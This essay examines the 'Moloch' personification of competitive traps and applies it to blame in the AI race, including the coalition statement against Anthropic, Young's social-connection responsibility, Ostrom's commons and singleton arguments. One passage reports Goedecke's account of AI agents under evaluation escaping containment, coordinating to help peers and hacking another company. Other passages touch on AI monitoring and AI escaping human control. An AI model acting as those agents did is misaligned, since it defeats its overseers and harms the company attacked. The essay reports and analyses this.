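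People can distrust evolution without personifying it if they only mean that they expect no help from it, just as they distrust a ladder that might break. The philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from mere reliance by noting that we are disappointed when a thing we rely on fails, but can feel betrayed when a person we trust lets us down. Distrust of evolution becomes personification when somebody feels that evolution has cheated them. Alexander's essay encourages this sense of betrayal, since it ends with a wish to kill Moloch, which is not how people respond to an object that has merely failed them.

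The drawback of fully following the reader's advice is that someone who thinks of a corporation as a process with no more agency than the weather can no longer blame it for anything, which is what the other group of critics is worried about.

### The train nobody can stop

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) contains a recent version of their complaint. So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He notes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. Their "excuse", as he calls it, is that they can't stop the race to build these machines but can take part more safely than their competitors.

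Soares says he isn't sure what is right in such circumstances, but he is sure that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances.*" He doesn't mention Moloch, but an executive could use the name in the same way as the train, and could take the wording almost directly from Alexander's remark about cut-throat industries.

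In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called this excuse reification, which means treating something that people do together as if it were a natural force. An employer who says that market forces set the wage is reifying the market. He is partly right, because he can't change the going rate alone. But employers, customers and legislators produce that rate together, and they could produce a different one.

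Liv Boeree, on Clearer Thinking, gives an example in which the excuse is true but still weak. A runner faces 30 opponents, and each has a 5 percent chance of being on drugs. The chance that at least one of them is cheating is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The runner can therefore correctly tell herself that somebody in the race is probably doping. But on average only 1.5 of the 30 runners are, so nearly everyone she would be "keeping up with" is clean. In a large enough field, "somebody else will do it anyway" is almost always true, so it is weak evidence of what most competitors do.

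Some people in the AI industry do refuse. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His resignation proves that a researcher can leave, but it probably didn't slow either company much. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that what matters most is how free the leaders are to refuse "the Moloch game" and what they would lose by refusing. That is a better test than whether anybody had a choice, since almost everybody has some choice.

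Soares also describes a small argument over whom Coxon was blaming. When a television interviewer asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill everyone, Amodei said Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

### A statement that names one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

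Soares signed it, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026). Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition "rare", which is fair because its members would presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do next.

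The organisers acknowledge in their introduction to the statement that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because no other company presents itself as an AI safety company in the same way, so the accusation is as much about hypocrisy as about danger. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, another AI nonprofit, goes further. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" because, he says, its executives warn the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it is their competitive advantage.

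Amodei set out Anthropic's case in September. He argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, humanity either loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic has tried to find a middle way by being both careful and commercially successful, so that other companies have to compete with it on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". He says the company has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and reducing the risks, and has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators.

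Amodei agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but he doesn't think competition determines the outcome. In his November essay, he argues that builders can change the risk, which is nearly the opposite of blaming Moloch. This argument also leaves Anthropic more open to criticism, because a company whose leader thinks builders' choices matter so much has to answer for its own.

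One of those choices is how long to wait before using a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, can hardly find words for how inadequate he thinks this is. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 in the comparison to 85.

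Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The promise shows that a company in a race can hold back without waiting for its rivals, so "no choice" is too strong. But it shows only that the company can hold back for two weeks per model, and Amodei himself calls the promise a first small step.

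Months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* had given a more structural account of the problem. It described a "vicious cycle" in which developers loosen their safety commitments, AI advances faster, and the faster pace gives developers a reason to loosen them further. Someone can believe this and still sign a statement against one company. The important question is whether the cycle would run at the same speed without Anthropic.

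Naming Anthropic is like naming Steve on the lake if another company would take its place. Tegmark thinks Anthropic is driving the race, and his institute cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that Anthropic's work on self-improvement has nearly doubled the speed of AI development. Karpf also describes Anthropic as currently winning. If followers copy the leader's discoveries, as Arbel and Tokson argue, then the leader affects everyone's speed and deserves more of the blame than a company in fourth place. This argument applies to whichever company is in front, and that could change within a year.

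"Anthropic" is also a kind of personification, since it stands for thousands of people who don't all agree. But the company has a chief executive who can answer questions and a board that can change its policy. People who make a demand of Anthropic can find out whether it complied, which they can't do with Moloch.

### Should rivals share an enemy?

Boeree, probably the best-known public speaker on Moloch, told Clearer Thinking that it's useful to have "a bad guy with a name and a face", and compared Moloch to the final opponent in a video game. Her host, Spencer Greenberg, agreed, because people find it hard to care about a problem that arises by itself and easier to rally against an enemy. Boeree openly wants the villain that Carl complains about, as long as it isn't a person.

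Tegmark has used the name in a similar way. In 2023, shortly after his institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, he talked about Moloch in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He described executives who meant well, but commercial pressure kept them from slowing down alone. In September 2026 the institute devoted a podcast episode, *Visualizing Moloch*, to a short film about the AI race, with guest Tom Cozens. It had also interviewed Boeree on Moloch and AI.

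Tegmark's blaming nobody in 2023 is compatible with his blaming one company in 2026, because an executive who can't pause alone can still decide what to tell investors. However, a company that needs billions of dollars to stay in the race also competes for investors, so a defender of Anthropic could extend the 2023 excuse to cover the boasting. The name Moloch doesn't help anyone decide which actions the excuse should cover.

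In one kind of race, there is a good argument for blaming a shared enemy rather than each other. In Grace's assurance game with a 50 percent risk, each player should wait only if they are more than 80 percent sure that the other will. If a player is 85 percent sure, waiting has an average payoff of −1.5 and building has −1.75, so the player waits. If mutual accusations, true or false, reduce that confidence to 75 percent, waiting has an average payoff of −2.5 and building has −2.25, so the player builds even though nobody's goals have changed.

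Rivals who blame Moloch instead of each other might avoid that loss of confidence, but only if they believe the other side wants to escape too. A chief executive who says that Moloch forces everyone to race could lower their confidence just as much.

A human enemy can unite people at least as well as a god does. The coalition against Anthropic brought together people who want AI to stop and people who want it to go faster. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that its members "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. But any agreement to slow the race would have to include Anthropic, and the company may be unwilling to negotiate with a thousand people who have just united against it.

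Boeree talks about Moloch but still holds some people responsible. She says a trap often needs a few people selfish enough to do the bad thing first, and she thinks some traps are harder to escape than others. In her view, a country with 10 nuclear weapons had to build more if its enemy had 100, but nobody had to use the photo filters that make influencers look prettier. She says the filters made her dislike her own face in the original pictures. She spoke out against them and gained followers. Her experience may not be typical, since most people who give up the filters can't make popular videos about doing so.

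She also calls gossip a powerful tool against Moloch, because small communities used it to identify selfish people and punish them. This makes blame one of the payoffs. If the neighbours shun an owner who disconnects his filter, and he would pay more than $299 a month to avoid that, shame works as well as a fine. The statement against Anthropic could work the same way if the company lost investors or staff because of it. There is little sign of that so far. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in one, though nobody knows what it would have raised without the statement.

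### Who can change the rules, and who gains from them?

Young offers a way to hold people responsible for a structure without pretending one of them designed it. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move out with her two children because a developer is converting their building. Sandy wants to live nearer her job, but the flats there cost too much. She buys a car so she can look further away, and finds a flat she can afford. But the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she has spent her savings on the car, so she and her children may become homeless.

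Nobody in the story has broken a law or set out to harm Sandy, and some of the people she deals with are kind to her. Young still thinks Sandy suffers an injustice and not just bad luck, because the ordinary decisions of landlords, developers, home buyers and planners put many people in her position while giving others more and better choices.

Young contrasts two ideas of responsibility. Under the liability model, which courts use, someone is responsible for a harm if their own action caused it and they had no good excuse. Under what she calls the social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by working with others. She doesn't want the second model to replace the first. A landlord who lies to Sandy about the deposit is liable for the lie, however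 unjust the housing market is.

A structural explanation removes some kinds of responsibility and leaves others. Suppose all thousand fish farms are polluting and nobody earns anything. An owner who turns on a filter alone loses $299 a month, so "Moloch made me do it" is a decent excuse for leaving it off. It doesn't excuse refusing to sign a contract that binds nobody until all thousand owners have signed, because signing costs nothing and each owner gains $700 a month if everyone signs.

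Young suggests judging how much to expect of different people by their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. These criteria hardly distinguish one owner on the lake from another, since they all have the same power and nobody gains from the trap. That is unusual, and it may be why it is so easy to conclude from the lake example that nobody is to blame.

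The people involved in the AI race are in much less equal positions. A junior researcher can resign, as Coxon did, but can't set a company's policy. The head of a leading company can, and also has lawmakers' attention. Governments have the most power over the rules because they can bind every company in their territory. Shareholders gain a great deal if the race goes well and have limited liability if it doesn't. The public has the strongest interest in safety compared with what it stands to gain, but it is hard to organise. Employees are easier to organise, and more than a thousand had already signed the call for a slowdown in July.

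By these standards, the accusation about lobbying is more serious than the accusation about racing. Competition partly excuses a company for racing, because it may fall behind if it slows down alone. A company that works against a rule slowing every company equally needs a different excuse, because the rule wouldn't put it behind. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asks Anthropic both to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Anthropic could lose its lead by stopping. Pushing for the law would hurt its position against American rivals far less, though it could still object that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

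Anthropic's record on regulation is disputed. Aguirre's institute says the company wouldn't back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts overwhelmingly criticised the company's own draft bill, which leaked in October. Amodei says Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation. A company can oppose a bill because it is badly written or because it would cost money, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They could get some evidence from whether the company proposes a replacement that would restrict it just as much.

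Young was wary of blame because she thought people who feel accused defend themselves, point at someone else and do nothing about the structure. Allen's reason for keeping Moloch is similar. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objects that this is too forgiving. If people have a responsibility to act and don't, after a while they have failed in it, yet Young never holds the failure against them. Nussbaum is surely right. An owner who turned down the contract in January can still say in June that he couldn't have cleaned the lake alone, but the other owners have good reason to hold his refusal against him.

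## How naming a god shapes the remedy

Cleaning up the lake takes a contract and a court that will enforce it, but Alexander's essay ends with a call to kill a god. Earlier in the essay, he discusses two writers who use a different god's name for similar forces. Nick Land thinks people should obey this god, and the blogger Warg Franklin wants to wall it off. All three writers describe much the same kind of competition, so something else must explain why their remedies differ.

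### Obedience and walls

Land made the name Gnon by reversing the initials of "Nature or Nature's God". Eruditorum Press' *A Brief Magical Ritual to Neuter the Alt-Right* (2016), a mocking post by an opponent of his politics, notes that he meant the name as a stand-in to avoid a tedious debate about who or what Gnon is. Presumably, believers can take the name to mean God, while atheists can take it to mean physics.

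As Alexander reports the argument, modern societies do things that nature punishes, such as supporting people who couldn't survive alone, and refuse to hear about the consequences. Societies that do this for too long, the argument goes, decline and fall. Land compares Gnon to Rudyard Kipling's "Gods of the Copybook Headings", old maxims such as "If you don't work you die" that return to punish a generation that has forgotten them.

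Actions have consequences whatever anyone believes, but people don't have to treat those consequences as orders. If caring for disabled people costs a country 2 percent of its income, the country can decide the care is worth paying for. When the cost is described as a god's displeasure, paying it looks like disobedience. Alexander makes a similar point by supposing that patriarchy really did make societies stronger. Selection would then favour it regardless of the harm to women, just as selection operates regardless of the harm to caterpillars, but people could still decide to care about the women. He also doubts that obedience helps a society in the long run, since the process that favours the society now may later replace it.

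Franklin's essay *Capturing Gnon* names four "horsemen": capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the spread of ideas because they are catchy). He wants a society that uses a strong central authority and binding traditions to make these forces serve people or keep them out. Alexander admires the essay but thinks these defences will fail. He expects neighbours without such limits to grow stronger, after which the society can lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more on its defences.

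Whether that last choice is ruinous depends on growth rates. Suppose the garden and its neighbours start with equal incomes, and the wall costs the garden 2 percent of the neighbours' income each year. If the neighbours grow by 3 percent a year and the garden by 1 percent, the wall costs a fifth of the garden's income after 117 years and all of it after 200. If both grow at the same rate, the wall always costs 2 percent of the garden's income. So Alexander's objection applies to a garden that keeps falling behind its neighbours, and he assumes every garden will.

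### "Only another god can kill Moloch"

Alexander concludes that if technology keeps wearing down the restraints on competition, and any society that protects its values loses to one that doesn't, the only lasting protection is "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

Alexander finds a candidate in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If people can build a machine smarter than themselves, that machine can design a smarter one, and so on. This might happen so fast that one machine gets far enough ahead to prevent any rival. Alexander thinks that several such machines at once would doom humanity, but that one machine with human values could protect those values permanently. He took the name of Elua, Moloch's rival in the essay, from Jacqueline Carey's *Kushiel* novels.

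The game theory supports some of this argument but not all of it.

| Part of the argument | Do the payoffs support it? |
|---|---|
| Something must make defecting unprofitable | Yes |
| An enforcer must be able to reach every competitor | Yes, if those out of reach can do serious harm |
| There must be a single ruler | No, anything that changes the payoffs will do |
| The ruler will want what people want | No, the payoffs say nothing about its aims |

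Defeating Moloch would not necessarily save what people value, but the story of rival gods makes it seem so. If Moloch is a god, it seems natural that only a god could defeat him, and that any god who did so would be on our side. Yet Alexander himself describes a superintelligence that turns everything into paper clips, and calls this "the ultimate trap". This trap has only one player, so it isn't multipolar. The machine would end every arms race and all pollution, but it would also destroy everything people value.

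Richard Ngo objects to the idea of a single ruler. Carl, the sceptic in his dialogue, says Alexander treats "coordinate" as if it meant "centralise power", so that every society falls somewhere on a line between Moloch and one man in charge. Free speech and the limited liability company don't fit on that line, because people had to invent them and they help strangers work together without a planner. Alexander saw Moloch in Las Vegas, but Carl sees thousands of employees who work harder than they need to, in a city that doesn't use most of the possible ways to take money from drunk tourists.

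Carl's examples do depend on some central power, since a limited liability company is of little use without courts. But courts enforce a few rules and let people decide what to build, whereas Alexander's gardener dictates where everything goes.

Alexander acknowledges a trade-off in which complete central control risks another Stalin, while complete freedom from central authority leaves people stuck in every trap there is. He calls this a really hard problem. In the lake example, a king could take $699 of the $700 each owner earns a month under him and still leave them all better off than with no king. People's gain from having a ruler therefore does little to limit what he can take.

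He also says a monarch has permanently won every competition, so no incentives distort his judgement. Several of his first readers objected that a king depends on generals and officials and has to keep them loyal or lose his throne. Even Stalin needed the army and the party elite. An artificial gardener might not need generals, which would make it a better candidate for Alexander's purpose but would also mean that nobody could remove it.

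### The strongest case for a singleton

Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. That decision-maker could be a dictator or a world federation that can reliably enforce its laws.

The best argument for one comes from Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), which criticises Alexander's essay for blurring two problems. The first is coordination failure, as when rival powers might race to settle the universe and burn most of its resources on the way, though they would all prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everybody wants a way out and better technology may help them find one.

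The second problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap, which they often aren't. An agent that wants happiness and one that wants paper clips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them. The researcher Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, because the good agent can copy whatever works. The two agents could also agree not to waste resources by fighting, since both want resources left to use.

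Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he calls a "locust". It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything wouldn't copy that strategy, and it couldn't negotiate with the locust either, because the locust gives up nothing it wants by burning the galaxy.

A small handicap can have a large effect over time. Suppose two powers start out equal and each grows by 10 percent a year on whatever it reinvests. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 percent of its resources each year on music. The first will be twice as large as the second after about 70 years and 152 times as large after 500. The second could postpone its music until the competition is over, but competition with a locust may never end.

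Carlsmith also mentions less exotic handicaps, such as refusing to lie or steal, or having to protect frail human bodies. Other agents may save effort by not caring whether their successors share their values. If such differences decide who wins, a treaty to stop wasteful racing won't be enough. Somebody has to keep the more ruthless agents from arising or growing too strong, indefinitely. That is a much better reason for a singleton than the fish farm example, because a contract could fix the fish farm problem.

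The danger to the musical power depends on whether a small power can defend itself against a large one. People have often told Carlsmith that defence has the advantage in space warfare, and their confidence surprises him. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, so they might be conscious, and their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, which is enormous but far less than the total loss Alexander predicts.

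The remedy frightens Carlsmith as well. It could mean limits on having children, settling space, developing technology or building weapons, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controllers might also be incompetent, or stop everyone from learning. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition. His conclusion is therefore fairly close to Alexander's, but his reasoning makes it clearer which competitors would need controlling.

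### Taking the god's place

In an essay that follows his discussion of "deep atheism", Carlsmith examines the wish for control behind Alexander's ending. People who trust neither nature nor competition may come to want to control everything, which means becoming God or building one. Alexander says he wants humans, or something that respects them, to rule the universe, though he wouldn't insist on doing it himself. Yudkowsky has argued that somebody must use AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example, which he doesn't advocate, is burning all the world's graphics processors. He uses it only to indicate how much power would be needed, but Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

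The gardener wants to rule the universe and use everything for its own purposes, which is the usual complaint about a dangerous AI. Carlsmith thinks a simplified version of Yudkowsky's view implies that all capable agents seek power. If they do, the only thing wrong with the paper-clip machine is its values. This view leaves out much of what people learned from Stalin. They built checks and balances and individual rights partly because they had seen what happens to people who are sure of their own good intentions.

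Carlsmith allows that accepting power that came freely and legitimately is very different from trying to become a dictator. Alexander's phrase "something on our side" makes this difference hard to see, because it could describe a democratic federation or a machine that five engineers built without asking anyone. Alexander made Elua the god of everything people love, so nobody needs to ask whose side he is on, but a real machine would have whatever values its builders managed to give it.

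Sean Goedecke, a technology blogger, argues in *Help peer* that Alexander's essay helped inspire the ambition to build such a machine. He writes that AI researchers are echoing the essay when they talk about the "machine god", and he guarantees, without giving evidence, that every well-known head of an AI laboratory has read it and been influenced by it. His comparison of the ideas is more convincing, because Alexander does present a superintelligence as the way out of the trap.

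Goedecke thinks the plan has a technical flaw, because the imagined god has one mind, like the giant computer in Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question*, while language models run as many copies. Hardware limits the size of a model, and a company that can train one can run thousands of instances of it at once. Amodei calls the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Goedecke expects the geniuses to fall into the same traps as people, since even intelligent agents defect when the incentives favor it.

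Goedecke's evidence comes from an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and coordinated a hack of another company. One agent noted in its reasoning that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the group might find a route useful to all of them. Goedecke takes this as a bad sign because the agent cooperated only after finding a selfish reason to. The evidence is one line from one incident, so it reveals little about models in general.

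He thinks a machine could avoid the trap in two ways, if it is the only powerful agent or if its copies regard themselves as a single being. A third way, which seems less demanding, is for the copies to want the same result. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, each defection lowers the total payoff, so players who care only about the total will cooperate whatever the other player does, even if they think of themselves as separate people.

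That would remove the trap inside one company's datacentre but not between two companies. Goedecke notes that if the agents have no interests of their own, whoever writes their instructions is in control, and those people are still competing. The gardener then has to come from either one company defeating the rest or an agreement between them. An agreement would be ordinary coordination, which people can start work on without a machine god.

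### A god to serve and a god to forestall

Some accelerationists, who want to speed up AI development, have their own god. Lyddon's *Notes towards an accelerationist theology* describes Guillaume Verdon's movement, the "effective accelerationists", as mostly young engineers in San Francisco. Their name expresses both allegiance to effective altruism and contempt for it. Verdon drew on the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more. In Verdon's account, life, markets and AI are successive steps in this process. Followers speak, half jokingly, of a "thermodynamic god" whose will they serve by helping the process along.

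Carlsmith thinks that people who talk about the thermodynamic will of the universe still believe nature is on their side. If they only want to back the eventual winner, he suggests, they should work towards empty space, since the universe seems to be heading there. A god who will win regardless also doesn't need their help. Nor do the things accelerationists like always dissipate the most energy. A burning library, for example, dissipates energy faster than one open to readers. Carlsmith adds that few accelerationists worship power wherever it leads, and that many simply think technology is good and the risks are small. Evidence could change their minds about those claims more easily than about a cosmic will.

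In a 2025 post, plex borrows the figure of Pythia from Land to name what Moloch turns into if nobody stops him. The historical Pythia was the priestess who gave prophecies at Delphi, and plex uses her name for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction can change what people do now. A person who expects to regret a second packet of crisps may put it out of reach, and investors who expect automated companies to win will fund them and help them to win.

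According to plex, power is useful for almost any goal, so agents that devote everything to gaining it outcompete those that don't, until only power seeking is left. The same thing can happen inside a singleton, because its parts may compete with each other as cancer cells do in a body. If plex is right, installing a gardener doesn't end the selection that Alexander fears.

The remedy is to solve the problem permanently before anyone builds a sufficiently powerful machine. plex considers it wildly insufficient to reward AI systems for good behaviour or have them watch each other, and hopes instead for a machine that can detect changes in its own values and restore an earlier version of itself. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years, such a machine could have no more than about a one in a hundred million chance of an uncorrected failure per century.

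The thermodynamic god also draws heavily on Land's ideas, and like Pythia it stands for a process that builds ever more capable machines regardless of what people want. Verdon's followers want to help this process, while plex wants to prevent it. A believer and an opponent can therefore mostly agree on how the process works, and the name they use for the god mainly indicates whether they like where it leads.

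### Cooperation that pays for itself

A year after his essay on Moloch, Alexander published a gentler myth, *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). In it, the Goddess of Cancer creates living things and orders them to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival sings to them about flowers and dolphins. They long for what she describes, but say they can't disobey their maker. She answers that they don't have to, because single cells that join together become animals, which can reach new islands and multiply far beyond the cells that stayed in the swamp. Later, animals form packs and hives, and villages unite for trade and protection. Each time, the Goddess of Cancer returns with tumours, thieves or wars, but some of the cooperation survives.

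This remedy works with competition, since each new form of cooperation spreads by giving its members an advantage. But the story treats several reasons for this as one. The cells in a body are nearly identical genetically, so by the rule C/B < F_ST, nearly any sacrifice that helps the others more than it harms the cell making it will spread. Ants in a nest are also close relatives, mostly sisters. Trading villages aren't closely related, and they cooperate because both sides profit. The owners on the lake have neither kinship nor a trade that would make clean water profitable for each of them, so her method won't help them unless they merge into something larger, as the cells did.

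The ending has rulers too, since the goddess shows people a galaxy of billions of different beings "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels".

*Meditations on Moloch* contains a real example of persuasion limiting a movement's growth without anyone having to forbid large families. Quiverfull is a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2 percent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be more than half of it within three generations. This is right if all the children stay. But according to an article by the movement, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults, though its supporters hoped to do better. At that rate, a couple with eight children raises only 1.6 adult members, and the movement shrinks by a fifth each generation unless it attracts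 converts. Alexander is only partly reassured, because persuasion also spreads ideas that are catchy and false.

### A fund named after its enemy

In 2019 a group led by the entrepreneur Ameen Soleimani started MolochDAO, named after the problem they hoped to defeat. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose rules run as software on a blockchain. MolochDAO paid for work on Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether. Everyone who uses Ethereum benefits when its basic software improves, so each user would rather let the others pay.

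Members put ether into a common fund and received voting shares. The fund's most original rule, called "ragequit", let a member who disliked a decision leave with a proportional part of the money before the decision took effect. Suppose there are 1,000 shares backed by 1,000 ether, and the members vote to give a team of programmers 50 new shares. The team can cash them in for 47.6 ether, which costs the other shareholders just under 5 percent of their holdings. If the holders of 500 shares object and leave first, they take 500 ether, and the grant then costs the remaining shareholders about 9 percent.

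The rule protects a minority from the majority, a protection that the owners under a King of the Lake lack. But it can't make anybody pay. A company that uses Ethereum and contributes nothing gets the same improvements as the members, just as Mike benefited from the Filter Pact without joining it.

In May 2019 Vitalik Buterin and Joseph Lubin, two of Ethereum's founders, pledged 1,000 ether each. The Ethereum Foundation and Lubin's company ConsenSys pledged another 2,000 between them, bringing the total to 4,000 ether, worth roughly $700,000 at the time. Both founders owned a lot of ether, so they stood to gain more from improvements to the network than an ordinary user did. Similarly, the company with 301 fish farms runs a filter because it owns so much of the lake.

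MolochDAO made modest grants to developers, but it was never Ethereum's main source of money. The Ethereum Foundation alone planned to spend about $30 million in the following year. MolochDAO had more influence through its code, which many other groups copied. One of them, The LAO, used it to invest for profit.

### Commons that their users manage

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had shared pastures, irrigation canals and fisheries for decades or centuries without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argues against the assumption that only a government or private ownership can save a shared resource. Alexander's king corresponds to government, and merging the farms corresponds to private ownership.

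One of her examples is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error they settled on a system. Each September they list the fishing sites, which are far enough apart that the nets don't interfere, and draw lots for them. Every day until January each boat moves one site east, and after that they move west, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there that morning and will notice anyone who has taken it.

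In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to do the job. Everyone could easily check the number of cows against the winter hay.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. They made clear who could use the resource, their rules suited local conditions, and users could help change those rules. The people who watched for cheating were users or answered to them. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeat offences brought larger ones. Users could also settle disputes without much trouble or expense, and the government at least let them make their own rules.

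Her laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner support part of this. Groups that could talk and then choose their own system of fines got about 90% of the possible earnings from a shared resource. When groups could fine each other but not talk, the fines used up most of what they gained.

These findings count against the idea that only a god can kill Moloch, but they have limits. The largest group in her main cases had about 15,000 people, and each case was within a single country. She also describes failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, further along the Turkish coast, where newcomers and larger boats kept arriving and no agreement held. She considered even Alanya's system fragile, partly because the fishers' right to make their own rules had only weak official support.

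It also helped her successful groups that their members all wanted there to be fish or grass next year, even when they disagreed about who should get it. A small fine and an angry neighbour are enough to restrain someone who wants that, but they would not stop one of Carlsmith's locusts.

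## What experiments show about personifying language

A reader of Alexander could favor a gardener or something like Alanya's lottery of fishing sites, and the choice may depend on how the trap is described. Psychologists have tested how such wording affects what people predict, which remedies they favor and where they place blame, using descriptions of share prices, evolving animals, crime and AI. None of these experiments used Moloch, Azathoth or any other god, so they give only indirect evidence about the effects of those names.

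### Shares that climb

Financial reporters often describe a share index as if it were alive, saying it climbs, fights its way upward or flirts with 2,000 points. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, call these agent metaphors. In object metaphors, an index drops off a cliff or bounces back. An index is a good test case because it has no will and its daily movements are close to random, so a rise today is no reason to expect another tomorrow.

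In their first study, 64 undergraduates at Cornell University played investors. Each saw six days of prices for the Nasdaq index, three rising and three falling, with a commentator's description that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. Some saw the prices as a chart and others as a table of numbers. They then forecast the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The figures below are the average forecast after rising days minus the average after falling days, so students who expected no trend to continue would score 0.

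| Commentary | With a chart | With a table of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors roughly tripled the tendency to expect a trend to continue when it was shown in a chart. Across both formats the effect was small, explaining about 4 percent of the variation that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared of 0.043). Something is also wrong with the numbers, because the published significance tests only make sense for about 108 participants.

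It isn't clear that the students came to think of the index as an agent. They also guessed what the commentator expected, and with charts the agent metaphors shifted those guesses about twice as much as they shifted the students' own forecasts. Once Morris and colleagues controlled for these guesses, the metaphors had no further detectable effect. So the students may have taken "climbed" as a hint from an expert. Morris and colleagues answer that a hint should work as well beside a table as beside a chart, but for the students' own forecasts the difference between the two formats could easily be due to chance.

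Alexander says outright that he expects the traps to get worse. If the name Moloch adds to his readers' expectations, the effect should show when conditions change. Someone who pictures a god fouling the lake may expect the water to stay dirty even after filters drop to 50 cents a month, much as some of the students expected the Nasdaq to keep moving in the same direction.

Reporters use agent metaphors more for good news. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of three indexes from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000, of which 569 used agent metaphors and 433 used object metaphors. The more an index had gained, the larger the share of agent metaphors (r = 0.27), and the more it had lost, the larger the share of object metaphors (r = 0.33). Moloch doesn't fit this pattern, because he is an agent who drags things down. That may not matter much, since agent metaphors used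 with charts made students expect both falls and rises to continue.

### Animals that want to change

Yudkowsky's complaint about the Evolution Fairy has a counterpart in research on teaching. For *Anthropomorphizing Science* (*Merrill-Palmer Quarterly* 59, no. 2, 2013), Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans told 88 children aged 5 to 12 about animals that had changed over time. One version explained the change by what the animals wanted, another by what they needed to survive, and another by natural selection. The children who heard about wants were the least likely to interpret the change correctly. Those who heard about needs did about as well as those who heard about natural selection.

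That is a little surprising, because no animal gets thicker fur by needing it. Perhaps talk of needs does little harm as long as nobody describes the animals as planning. In Okasha's terms, Legare and her colleagues tested the effect of stories that treat organisms as agents, whereas Azathoth treats selection as one. A child who hears that a moth wanted to be darker may well conclude that wanting makes moths darker. Nobody could conclude that from hearing selection called a blind idiot god, though they might draw other conclusions.

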